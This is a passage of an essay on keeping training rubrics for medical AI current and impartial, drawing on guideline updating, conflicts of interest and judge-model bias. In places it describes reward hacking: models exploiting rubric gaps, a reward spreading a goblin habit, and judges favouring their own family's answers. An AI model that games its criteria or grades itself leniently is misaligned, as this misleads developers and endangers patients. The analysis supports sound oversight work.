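No drug trial prompted that last change. The panel had assumed that a treatment for mild illness was important to patients if it kept 6 in 100 out of hospital. In 2023 it lowered the threshold to 1.5 in 100, because serious illness had become rarer, drugs were easier to get and doctors were more confident of their safety. It had found no evidence of what patients thought. By the new estimates, 6% of high-risk patients, 3% of moderate-risk patients and 0.5% of low-risk patients would need hospital care.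 Under the old threshold, a drug would have had to prevent every admission to be worth giving even to high-risk patients. Under the new one, a drug that halves the risk is worthwhile for high-risk patients (3 fewer admissions per 100) and just worthwhile for moderate-risk patients (1.5 fewer), but not for low-risk patients (0.25 fewer).

Casirivimab-imdevimab, a pair of laboratory-made antibodies, is an even harder case for anyone who relies on source records. The panel earlier supported its use based on clinical trials, but now strongly recommends against it for all patients. The panel still considers the trial results accurate, but the virus had changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies did not adequately neutralise the new variants. No journal will retract those trials, so a criterion that rewards recommending the antibodies could reward useless advice even though its source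 records show no problem.

The panel accepted laboratory tests as a reason to stop using a drug, but it still demands clinical trials before recommending a new one. Barber, White and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in *Australian National Clinical Evidence Taskforce COVID‐19 drug treatment guidelines* as perhaps the greatest challenge their panel faced. The Australian panel's process for drug treatments admitted only randomised trials, so it had to set up a new working group to assess laboratory data. Developers of criteria should likewise decide in advance what evidence is enough to suspend a criterion, and they can require less evidence to suspend one than to add it.

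In an update, the panel reconsiders only the recommendations that the new information affects. It looks for consensus and votes only if it can't find one, which it did not need to do for the fourteenth version. The advice to give corticosteroids to severely ill patients has not changed since September 2020. A status line below it gives that date and notes that the evidence summary changed in July 2021 and that the fourteenth version left the recommendation unchanged. Readers can therefore tell whether unchanged advice has been checked. NHMRC's *Updating* (2024), from Australia's medical research council, similarly tells developers to mark each recommendation with the date of its last review.

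Even this careful system has inconsistent dates. The heading above the antibody advice gives the date as 13 January 2023, but the status line below it lists only September 2021 and March 2022. A program that took its dates from the status line could attach the current advice to the wrong version.

Old copies are a more serious problem. The page for WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) lists all 14 previous versions with their dates and labels them as outdated. But *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)*, the final text in The BMJ, stops at the fourteenth version and refers readers to WHO's website for anything later. A generator that found the journal article, or the copy in Uruguay, would be using a genuine WHO guideline that is no longer in force. It should be required to check the issuing organisation's list of versions before it writes any criteria.

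### The work of keeping advice current

The Australian taskforce that wrote Barber's guideline had made more than 200 recommendations and 134 updates by May 2023, according to the Australian Living Evidence Collaboration's *Commonwealth Government COVID-19 Response Inquiry*. More than 200 clinicians contributed over 26,000 unpaid hours, or roughly 190 hours per update, although some of that time must have gone into the original recommendations, and the figure excludes paid staff. New evidence took 17 days on average to reach the published guideline, which is impressive given that all 35 member organisations had to agree. The government nevertheless decided to end the taskforce's contract. According to The Medical Republic's *Covid evidence taskforce funding pulled*, the taskforce announced this just two weeks before the money ran out.

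Updating a guideline often leaves its recommendations unchanged. The Australian stroke guidelines began with monthly searches on all 88 of their topics. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022) examined 44 of these topics in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?* New studies had entered the evidence for 40, but recommendations had changed for only 16 by the time of publication. When asked how often to search, experts on the guideline chose monthly in only three of 57 assessments. In *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024) report that over half of the developers who answered a question about workload said the living approach had increased it. Users liked the living guidelines, and 69% of those who answered trusted them more than the old static version. However, only about 1% of the people on the mailing list took part in the survey,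 and they were probably the keenest.

NHMRC's *Living evidence and guidelines* recommends continual updating only where a topic is very important, the right advice is uncertain and new evidence is likely soon. Small studies that agree with the existing advice can go on a list until there are enough to justify an update. Under this approach, each update costs far less than a traditional one, but there are more of them. Developers could sort their criteria in the same way. Criteria about drugs for a new virus might need a weekly search, while a yearly search is enough for the criterion about calling an ambulance for chest pain.

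Documents described as "living" are not always kept up to date. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 76 reviews whose authors had promised to keep updating them. The median review had reached two versions. Among those with a stated schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 carried a notice that its authors had stopped. Updates to the WHO guideline have also slowed, from 12 versions in its first two years to three in the next three years. That may be reasonable for COVID-19 in 2025, and readers can judge from the dated list of versions.

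### OpenAI's goblins

Guideline developers can assume that a doctor who reads a corrected guideline will stop following the old one. But a trained model doesn't consult the criteria it was trained with when it answers, so correcting them doesn't affect its answers until someone retrains it. The best-documented example is the habit OpenAI's models developed of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, which the company explains in *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026).

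OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to look into the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

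Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in answers using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy answers as in all others.

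The instruction explained some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had not meant to reward goblins, and it doesn't say whether the reward took the form of a written rubric. A criterion such as "uses playful language" could easily have the same effect if the judge counted mentions of goblins as playful.

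The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality. Yet as goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from one setting to the others. It also describes how reusing answers can make this worse. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. The company then uses some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which strengthens the habit. When staff searched the example answers for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

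OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back, which only makes sense if the habit is still in the model and the instruction just suppresses it.

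The account is limited as evidence because OpenAI did not report training the same model again without the reward, which would have been the cleanest test of the cause. It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the reward and how much from the reused answers. Either way, the practical problem is that the next model had the habit even though the company had removed the reward.

### Finding what a withdrawn criterion has touched

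Mentions of goblins fell in one version of GPT-5.4 after March, but OpenAI attributes this to the end of the Nerdy personality. The model had not unlearned anything; users had stopped getting the answers that contained most of the goblins. A developer who withdraws a medical criterion could also mistake a drop in the related behavior for unlearning, for instance if the affected questions became less common for an unrelated reason.

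Rolling back to an earlier model would not have helped much either. OpenAI reversed the sycophancy update when it was a few days old and the previous version was ready to use. But the goblins went back at least as far as GPT-5.1, so removing them by rollback would have meant giving up several generations of improvements.

Bad medical advice would be harder to clean up than goblins. A search for the word finds nearly all of them, and even then somebody has to spare the frogs. For answers about beta-blockers, as for the criteria themselves, a word search would not be enough. The developer would need to know which answers had earned points from the withdrawn criterion. If every stored answer carries the identifiers of the criteria that scored it, and every model carries a list of the data that trained it, the developer can follow a withdrawal in four steps:

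1. Stop using the criterion in all current training runs.
2. Find the stored answers that it rewarded, and keep them out of future training data until somebody has checked them.
3. List every model, finished or still in training, that learned from the criterion or from those answers.
4. Ask each of these models the relevant questions and, where the bad advice persists, train it again with a corrected criterion.

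GPT-5.5 would have been on the list in step 3. The developer might still finish training such a model, since starting again is very expensive, but would know about the fault before the first tester saw a goblin in the model's output. A temporary instruction is a sensible precaution in the meantime, provided it is recorded as temporary.

### Criteria that change during training

All of this assumes that a criterion stays the same until someone revises it. Some newer methods rewrite the rubric while the model is learning from it, for good reason. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a rubric only approximates quality, and that a model trained against the same criteria for long enough learns to exploit the gaps. This tends to happen late in training, after the model has gained most of the benefit of the rubric. Whoever wrote the criteria beforehand could not have seen the answers the model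 would produce by then.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. The method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies a similar idea to a model that researches a question and writes a report. Its rubrics change to account for new evidence the model finds. *MetaRubric* also uses the trained model's answers to adapt the rubric.

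These methods make record-keeping awkward. Suppose an answer meets every positive criterion in the chest pain rubric and scores 12 out of 12. Halfway through training, the generator compares recent answers, finds that many frighten the man with lists of rare diseases, and adds a criterion that deducts 3 points for this. If the answer contains such a list, its score drops from 1.00 to 0.75, although the answer has not changed. Training still works because the algorithm compares answers scored on the same rubric at the same moment. But a chart of the average score would make the model look suddenly worse, and readers would need a record of the new criterion to know why.

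A training run that adds two criteria to each of 64 prompts at each of 500 steps produces 64,000 new criteria. They are easy to store, but no panel can read them all before they take effect, and by the time a reviewer objects to one, the model has already learned from it.

Developers can get some of the benefit while keeping a fixed text. *Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria unchanged but randomly ignores some of them at each step, so that the model can't rely on any particular one. It applies the same selection to all answers to the same prompt. A developer needs to record only the original rubric and the selection made at each step, and reviewers can approve everything in advance. However, dropping criteria cannot add one that nobody thought of.

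*RubricArmor* (2026) relies on its adversarial answers to find missing criteria, and argues that rubrics which change during training respond only to faults the model has already shown. The counterargument is that answers invented before training will miss some of what a real model discovers over thousands of steps. For medical training, a reasonable compromise would be to let the generator add criteria about padding, flattery or layout during a run, with a log of when each began and which answers prompted it. Any criterion that makes a medical claim would have to come from a set that reviewers had already approved.

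### What laboratories publish about versions

AI companies already publish successive versions of documents that state how they want their models to behave, so outsiders can see how those aims have changed, though these documents are not evaluation criteria. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec in dated editions and keeps older ones online for comparison. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer text that explains the reasons behind its principles.

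The criteria that produce the reward get no comparable treatment. The goblin account is unusually candid, but it quotes the instruction for the Nerdy personality and not the reward that caused the problem. It also doesn't give the date the reward was removed or list the models that had trained on it. The Codex instruction, by contrast, became public because OpenAI released the program's code. Users had already noticed the mentions of creatures by then, but a behaviour document would not have helped them find the cause, because no company would include an instruction to mention goblins in one.

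Publishing every criterion would make the rubrics easier to game and give away expensive work, so companies have some reason to refuse. They could still publish something like the WHO's list of versions, showing for each model the version of the rubrics used in training, the date of their last review, and which criteria have been withdrawn since then and why. A hospital using the model could then learn that a criterion about surgery had failed, and test the model's surgical advice before relying on it again.

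## Conflict of interest: people, companies and related models

A company that published its rubric versions would still choose its own criteria and make money from the models trained with them. Guideline developers have faced a similar conflict of interest for decades, because the doctors who know most about a drug have often worked for the company that sells it.

### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* credits this definition to the Institute of Medicine, and the World Health Organization has adopted it. For a member of a guideline panel, the primary interest is patients' health. Secondary interests include consulting fees, shares, promotion and prestige.

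The definition describes a situation, so the conflict exists before anyone makes a decision. A cardiologist who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict when the panel discusses that company's drug, even if she votes against it. Bias is a systematic error and can occur when nobody has a secondary interest, for instance if a panel reads only trials published in English. Corruption means that somebody traded a decision for a benefit, which an accuser has to prove.

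Intellectual commitment is harder to classify. A researcher who has argued for a treatment for 20 years may find it painful to admit that it doesn't work, and admitting it may damage her reputation. But everyone who knows a subject well has opinions about it, so a rule that treated every firm opinion as a conflict would disqualify most competent candidates.

Guideline organisations often leave these distinctions vague. Morciano, Basevi and colleagues (2016), in *Policies on Conflicts of Interest in Health Care Guideline Development*, examined 19 policies and found that six did not define a conflict. Only four had criteria for deciding whether a declared interest amounted to one. Under a Colombian university's policy, a conflict is evident when someone chooses the option that benefits them personally at the expense of the general interest. By that test, the cardiologist's shares would count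 as an evident conflict only after she had misused her vote.

### How common ties are and what they do

In 2002 Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues published a survey of 192 people who had written guidelines on common adult diseases. According to *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Industry*, 87% reported some interaction with drug companies, 58% had received research money and 38% had been employees or consultants. They had dealt with 10.5 companies on average. CMAJ (2011) reports that 59% had relationships with companies whose drugs were considered in guidelines they had written.

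The survey counted ties but couldn't measure whether they changed the advice. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines. Guidelines with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour a drug or device as those without, or about one extra favourable guideline in nine. The plausible range runs from 7% less likely to 69% more likely, so the ties may have had no effect.

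The researchers also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, which combined guidelines with advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. The estimate was again 1.26 (range 1.09 to 1.44). Across 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, members with financial conflicts were 14% more likely to vote for approval (range 7% to 21%).

Even the firmer numbers could arise without industry money influencing anyone. If companies hired more consultants for drugs that work well, guidelines on those drugs would have both more authors with ties and more favourable recommendations. Fifteen of the 21 studies in the review could not rule out differences of this kind. Lima and colleagues, who often criticise guidelines for their authors' conflicts, also call the size of the effect uncertain. Ties to industry probably do shift some recommendations, but these studies don't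 show which ones.

There is even less evidence about interests other than money. In a study of 12 guidelines, those with radiologist authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the range for that ratio (0.92 to 4.77) is wide and includes the possibility of no difference. Radiologists might favour screening because they earn from it, because they have seen it find tumours, or both.

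Audits of disclosure give much clearer results. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines with 254 authors and found that 135 authors had conflicts. Only three of those conflicts appeared in a guideline. Disclosure has since become more common, but many authors still omit conflicts. *Research Letter Examines Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tulk, 2018) describes a later study in which about a quarter of guidelines had an undeclared conflict.

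Organisations also break their own rules about who may serve. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports that, of 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 25 issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial relationships with biomedical companies. Some of those relationships may have had nothing to do with the guideline's subject. *Conflicts of Interest Among Infectious Diseases Clinical Practice Guideline Authors* distinguishes conflicts from other ties. Of 149 authors of ten American guidelines, 71 disclosed a tie to a drug company, and 48 had a tie that counted as a conflict. In four of the ten guidelines, at least half of the authors had a conflict.

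### The sepsis guidelines

Eli Lilly sold drotrecogin alfa, under the name Xigris, to treat severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A large trial had reported that the drug saved lives, but the US drug regulator's advisers split evenly on whether to approve it, the Sun Journal reported. The regulator approved it in 2001 for patients at high risk of death. A course cost $6,800, and sales fell far short of predictions.

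According to KPBS's *Report Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses* (2006), a public relations firm hired by Lilly spread the message that the price of Xigris was forcing doctors to ration it, and Lilly gave $2 million to a new task force on the ethics of rationing. The marketing programme also included the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which raised awareness of sepsis and then produced treatment guidelines. *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures* (Eichacker and Natanson, 2008) reports that Lilly paid more than 90% of the cost of these two phases and that many participants had relationships with the company.

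The guidelines came out in March 2004 and gave Xigris one of the highest ratings. A supplement published eight months later did not mention new trial data that cast further doubt on the drug's benefit and confirmed that it could cause serious bleeding. The campaign then included Xigris in a "bundle", a set of treatments used to measure hospitals' performance, and sought to work with the body that accredits American hospitals. Of these steps, the bundle is the most like training on a rubric, because a hospital could have raised its score by giving the drug to more patients.

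At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines, but the Infectious Diseases Society of America did not. Lilly denied any part in the guidelines' content. It told the trade magazine MM+M that the campaign had worked independently and that everyone had discussed the funding openly. In October 2011 the company withdrew Xigris after a new trial found no improvement in survival.

The withdrawal doesn't prove that Lilly's money bought the rating. The campaign's grading system was based on the type of evidence, regardless of the controversy about it, so a panel with no ties to Lilly might also have rated a large positive trial highly. Money more plausibly explains how quickly use of a disputed drug became a performance measure, although many participants surely believed they were saving lives.

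The critics also had positions to defend. Peter Eichacker, lead author on the 2006 article that made the affair widely known, had voted against the drug's approval while advising the regulator. Readers could check his argument against the published trials, but it would have been much harder for them to work out what the panel would have recommended without Lilly's funding.

### The WHO's opioid guidelines

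In 2011 and 2012 the World Health Organization published two documents on pain relief, one advising governments on keeping controlled medicines available to patients and the other covering drugs for children with persisting pain. On 22 May 2019 two members of the US Congress released a report accusing Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, of shaping both. *Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma's corrupting influence* (Office of Katherine Clark, 2019) says that Purdue funded organisations, people and research to influence the advice. *U.N. agency is accused of helping Purdue Pharma spread opioid epidemic* (NBC News, 2019) says the report found no scientific support for one disputed statement, that fewer than 1% of patients become dependent.

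The organisation withdrew both documents within a month. WHO's *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019) gave two reasons: concerns about "perceived conflicts of interest declared by certain experts", and some advice that no longer matched the evidence. A version dated 20 June listed the new evidence first. In *Statement from Congresswoman Katherine Clark in response to World Health Organization rescinding*, Clark (2019) welcomed the decision but rejected the suggestion that the risks of opioids were unknown when the documents came out.

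The withdrawal dismayed doctors who treat dying patients. A palliative care statement, the *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019), said the claim that Purdue had influenced the guidance was false. The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on the Revocation of WHO Guidelines on Opioid Use* (2019) complained that nobody had consulted the medical profession, and that doctors in countries without their own laws on these drugs had lost support and regulation. In June 2025, six years after the withdrawal, WHO (2025) announced a new guideline on national policies for controlled medicines.

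The experts had declared their interests as intended, but disclosure only makes a risk visible. Without a record of which experts had shaped which recommendations, the organisation couldn't easily separate suspect advice from sound. It withdrew all the advice, although by its own account only some of it was out of date.

A developer could end up in the same position if it learned that a drug company had paid one of its rubric suppliers. The developer would want to find the criteria about that company's products and have someone without conflicts of interest review them, while keeping the supplier's other work.

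### The 2015 principles

In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, published nine principles, which cover financial, intellectual and personal conflicts, as the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* explains. They repeat much of the 2011 American standards but say more about what to do with experts who have conflicts:

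- Disclosure. Everyone on the panel, including patients, declares interests on a standard form, updates the form at each meeting, and accepts that the public can read it.
- Leadership. If a chair without conflicts is impossible to find, a co-chair without them leads the panel.
- Recusal. Experts with conflicts may join the discussion of particular topics, but nobody with a direct financial conflict helps decide what a recommendation says or how strong it is.
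- Oversight. A separate committee writes the rules and applies them.

The usual objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. Choudhry, whose survey showed how common industry ties were, still told CMAJ that banning everyone with ties would be unrealistic. According to *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, 57% of American doctors, and 74% of specialists in cancer and blood diseases, received at least one payment from industry between 2013 and 2022. A leukaemia panel limited to the other 26% of those specialists might lack anyone who had run a major trial.

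However, these figures count any payment, and a rule could set a threshold or look only at companies with a product at stake. The recusal rule also deals with much of the objection, because the panel can question the trial's leader and then decide without her. Some influence will remain, since a respected expert can persuade a panel without voting. But a panel that never heard from her might overlook why half of the patients stopped taking the drug.

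### Companies that write, sell and fund criteria

A model that writes criteria has no shares or career, so the conflicts of interest lie with the people and companies around it. The developer has the most obvious one. Its primary duty when training a chatbot to answer medical questions is to reward answers that are good for patients, but it also wants customers to keep using the chatbot, good results to advertise, and few lawsuits.

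These interests can influence criteria in different ways. A criterion that rewards inviting the patient to come back with more questions could improve care, increase use of the product, or both. Fear of lawsuits could have the opposite effect and lead to a rubric that rewards telling everyone with a cold to see a doctor. Either could happen without anyone acting dishonestly. The employee who approves the criterion may sincerely believe in it and also receive a bonus if more people use the product.

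Companies that sell rubrics, or the expert labour behind them, have an interest in which method looks best. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) work at Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with data from human specialists. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, they argue for rubrics written by human experts. They trained a small model on 1,000 prompts with expert rubrics. Its average pass rate on new prompts from the same collection rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost to the level of a model about 60 times larger that had not had this training. Its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

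Surge AI did not write the two outside tests, which makes the result more credible. But the result compares the trained model with the same model before training, so it shows only that expert rubrics work. A buyer deciding between experts and a generator would need a comparison with machine-written rubrics, preferably run by someone who sells neither.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, became the subject of a dispute over its funding. The research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who was funding the work.

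In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the group should have been more open with its contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI would check results on problems OpenAI had not seen. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. There was still a conflict of interest, because OpenAI had paid for the test, could see the answers and stood to gain from a high score. Disclosure at the start would have taken little effort, and mathematicians who objected could have declined to take part.

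Testing on unseen problems deals with the risk more directly than disclosure does. Developers could do the same with rubrics by having outsiders write separate criteria and keeping them out of training. A model that improves on its developer's criteria but not on the outsiders' has probably learned the developer's preferences.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Related models can distort scores even when no company gains from it. In Rubricon, the judge, GPT-5 mini, is related to GPT-5.1, which wrote the strong answers, but not to the model that wrote the weak ones. A criterion that favors the strong answers by a large margin may therefore describe a better answer, or just one that sounds more like GPT-5.1. Training a Qwen model on Rubricon's criteria did raise its scores on physicians' criteria, so Rubricon's criteria can't reflect only a similarity to GPT-5.1's style.

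This is bias but not a conflict of interest, because GPT-5 mini gains nothing when GPT-5.1 does well. Remedies for conflicts of interest, such as dismissing a conflicted employee or publishing a list of funders, therefore won't change how a judge model scores answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much judge models overrate their own answers. They counted how often a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met when the answer failed it. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal, while a judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

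They tested 12 models as judges, first on criteria that a program can check. Some criteria were instructions such as "no commas". On these, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. Other criteria came from programming problems and were each about whether the code passes a certain test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's.

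That figure is high partly because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. When a judge makes very few errors on other models' code, a modest number on its own code produces a huge ratio. Models that write good code may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only solutions of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect.

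The medical results are more mixed. No program can check the verdicts on HealthBench, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as their reference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than the reference did, after adjusting for its general leniency. The small Gemma-4B model gave itself nearly 11 more. But only six of the 12 judges clearly favoured themselves, and four, including both Llama models, were clearly harder on their own answers than on others', so a developer can't assume either way whether a particular judge has this bias.

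Self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points and for some subjects, including communication and emergency referrals. The chest pain rubric contains both kinds of criteria, in its lines about the emergency call and the antacid. A judge model related to the one being graded would be most likely to score too leniently on those lines, where an error could kill the patient.

### What a mixed panel fixes

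One remedy is to have several unrelated judges vote. If one judge on a panel of five always passes answers from its own model family, even those that fail a criterion, it changes the result only when the other four split two against two. When Pombal and colleagues tried a five-family panel on the checkable instructions, self-preference fell, and accuracy stayed the same or rose for every member.

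Some self-preference remained because votes sometimes split evenly. A panel also can't correct an error that all its members share. If every judge has learned from similar websites that a confident tone means a good answer, they will all make the same mistake. For the same reason, the HealthBench figures may not reflect faults that most of the five reference judges shared.

The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of model families, so adding a poor judge only because it comes from a different company may make the scores worse.

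The researchers also found that self-preference fell when they removed the criteria on which judges disagreed most. This is safe enough for criteria about comma use, but in medicine, judges may disagree about a criterion because it concerns a difficult decision, such as whether a patient's symptoms justify an ambulance. A developer who deleted that criterion would stop training the chatbot on that decision. It would be better to send such criteria to a clinician.

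### Preference for relatives

Judges can also favour answers from other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with four families of open models. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the four families' answers in pairs, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own answers.

The natural way to measure favouritism is to see how much more a judge likes its own family's answers than the others'. By this measure the Qwen judge looked very biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge not at all. But Qwen's answers were simply better, and the other judges liked them too. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

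| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counting as half a win. Differences are calculated from unrounded figures. All four judges favoured answers from related models, including the Yi judge, which had looked impartial. Replacing a panel that represented all families equally with other combinations of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

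Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from related models. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word in a text, and by this measure related models' answers were on average about twice as predictable to the judges as other answers. Taking predictability into account reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish a cause, because something else about related models could produce both the predictability and the preference.

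More seriously, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. The researchers counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any real preference. The models were also fairly old, and their task was to compare answers. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when judges worked through a rubric. The study is therefore stronger evidence that family preference exists than of how large it is in current training.

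Neither experiment trained a model on the biased scores, and the bias could have a different effect in training. If a judge adds 4 points to every answer from a related model, the bonus cancels out, because the training algorithm compares only answers that the same model wrote. But a judge that scores predictable wording higher would give a larger bonus to the answers that sound most like its own. Training would then gradually pull the model toward the judge's style, even if the two were unrelated at the start.

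### A model that writes its own criteria

In the most extreme case, the model that writes the rubrics is also the model being trained. This can happen in DR-Rubric, the system in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. A small Qwen model searches for information about a question, collects facts and common mistakes, and turns them into a list of equally weighted requirements. It then trains on answers that a judge has scored against that list. The improved model writes new rubrics for the next round. The researchers ran three rounds on the same 1,000 prompts.

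A model that writes the rubric for its own answers could have an incentive to make the requirements easy. DR-Rubric's training does not create this incentive, because it rewards the model for good answers but not for writing requirements it can meet. Developers should avoid designs that also reward the model's rubric writing by the scores its answers later receive, because those designs would create the incentive.

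The more likely problem is a gap in the model's knowledge. If the model has no information that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, its answers will omit the danger and its rubric won't include a criterion for it. Every score can then rise while the warning is still missing. Searching for evidence reduces this risk because the model may find the warning, but only if it searches for the right thing.

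After one round of training, the model scored 57.0% on GPQA, a test of expert scientific questions, which was higher than its score after training on GPT-5's rubrics. GPQA has fixed correct answers, so a lenient judge or easy rubric can't have inflated the score. The first round also made the model worse at research tasks, but later rounds largely repaired this. After the third round, it again beat the version trained on GPT-5's rubrics on tests of expert knowledge, but it had by then received three times as much training, which may explain some of the lead.

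Three rounds are too few to show whether errors build up. The experiment does show that a model can learn something real from its own criteria, provided it uses outside evidence. However, anyone who looked only at the model's own rubrics would have missed the drop in research performance after the first round.

### Disclosure and recusal for models

A model can't usefully declare its interests, but its developer can publish a declaration for it. The declaration would name the generator, the judge and the trained model, the company behind each, and anyone who paid for the criteria or saw the test questions in advance. It should also list the models whose answers each of these models was trained on, because names can be misleading. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges favoured models that had trained on the judge's own output. Two models from different companies may be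 related in this way, and outsiders can't find out unless the companies tell them.

Recusal is easier with models than with people in some respects, because a developer can replace a judge model in an afternoon without the offence or lobbying that may follow when a person is excluded. It can still mean losing expertise, since the most capable judge may belong to the same family as the model being trained. The rule for experts with conflicts suggests a compromise in which a related model could propose criteria and point out possible errors, while unrelated judges decide whether an answer passes.

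Replacing the judge doesn't remove the company's conflict of interest. A developer could try six unrelated judges and keep the one that makes its chatbot look best. To prevent this, someone whose pay doesn't depend on the results should choose the judges before anyone has seen the scores. That person would have much the same role as a guideline panel chair who has no conflicts of interest.

Developers can also measure the influence of a suspect judge directly, whereas nobody can rerun the sepsis panel without Lilly's funding to see what it would have recommended. A developer can score 1,000 answers with a related judge and with several unrelated ones, then list the criteria on which the verdicts differ. A clinician who doesn't know which model wrote the answers or gave each verdict can then decide which judge was right.

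## What happens when a criterion becomes a target

Even when the criterion is well sourced and the judge is fair, a model can learn to give bad answers, because training reinforces whatever earns points. Giving better advice often earns them, but sometimes there is an easier way. American hospitals had the same problem in the 2000s, when official bodies began to score them on rules derived from guidelines.

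### Three ways to write the same advice

Take the treatment of pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. A guideline might advise doctors to start antibiotics promptly. A quality measure might report the share of a hospital's pneumonia patients who received a first dose within four hours of arriving. A training criterion might give an answer 5 points if it "recommends antibiotics within four hours". The wording hardly differs, but the effects do:

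| | Guideline | Quality measure | Training criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | A doctor's decision | A doctor's or hospital's score | A model's parameters |
| If the patient is an exception | The doctor departs from the advice | The hospital loses credit, unless the rule excludes such patients | The answer loses points, unless the rubric allows for the exception |
| Who can disregard it | Any doctor with a good reason | A doctor who accepts a lower score | Nobody, unless the developer changes the rubric |

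Suppose a woman of 84 arrives at a hospital short of breath, and her chest X-ray could mean pneumonia or heart failure. A doctor who follows the guideline can wait for a blood test before deciding whether to give an antibiotic. But if she turns out to have pneumonia, a late dose lowers the hospital's score. If she has heart failure, the measure excludes her, so giving her an unnecessary antibiotic doesn't affect the score. A doctor who cares about the score therefore has a reason to give the antibiotic before the diagnosis is clear.

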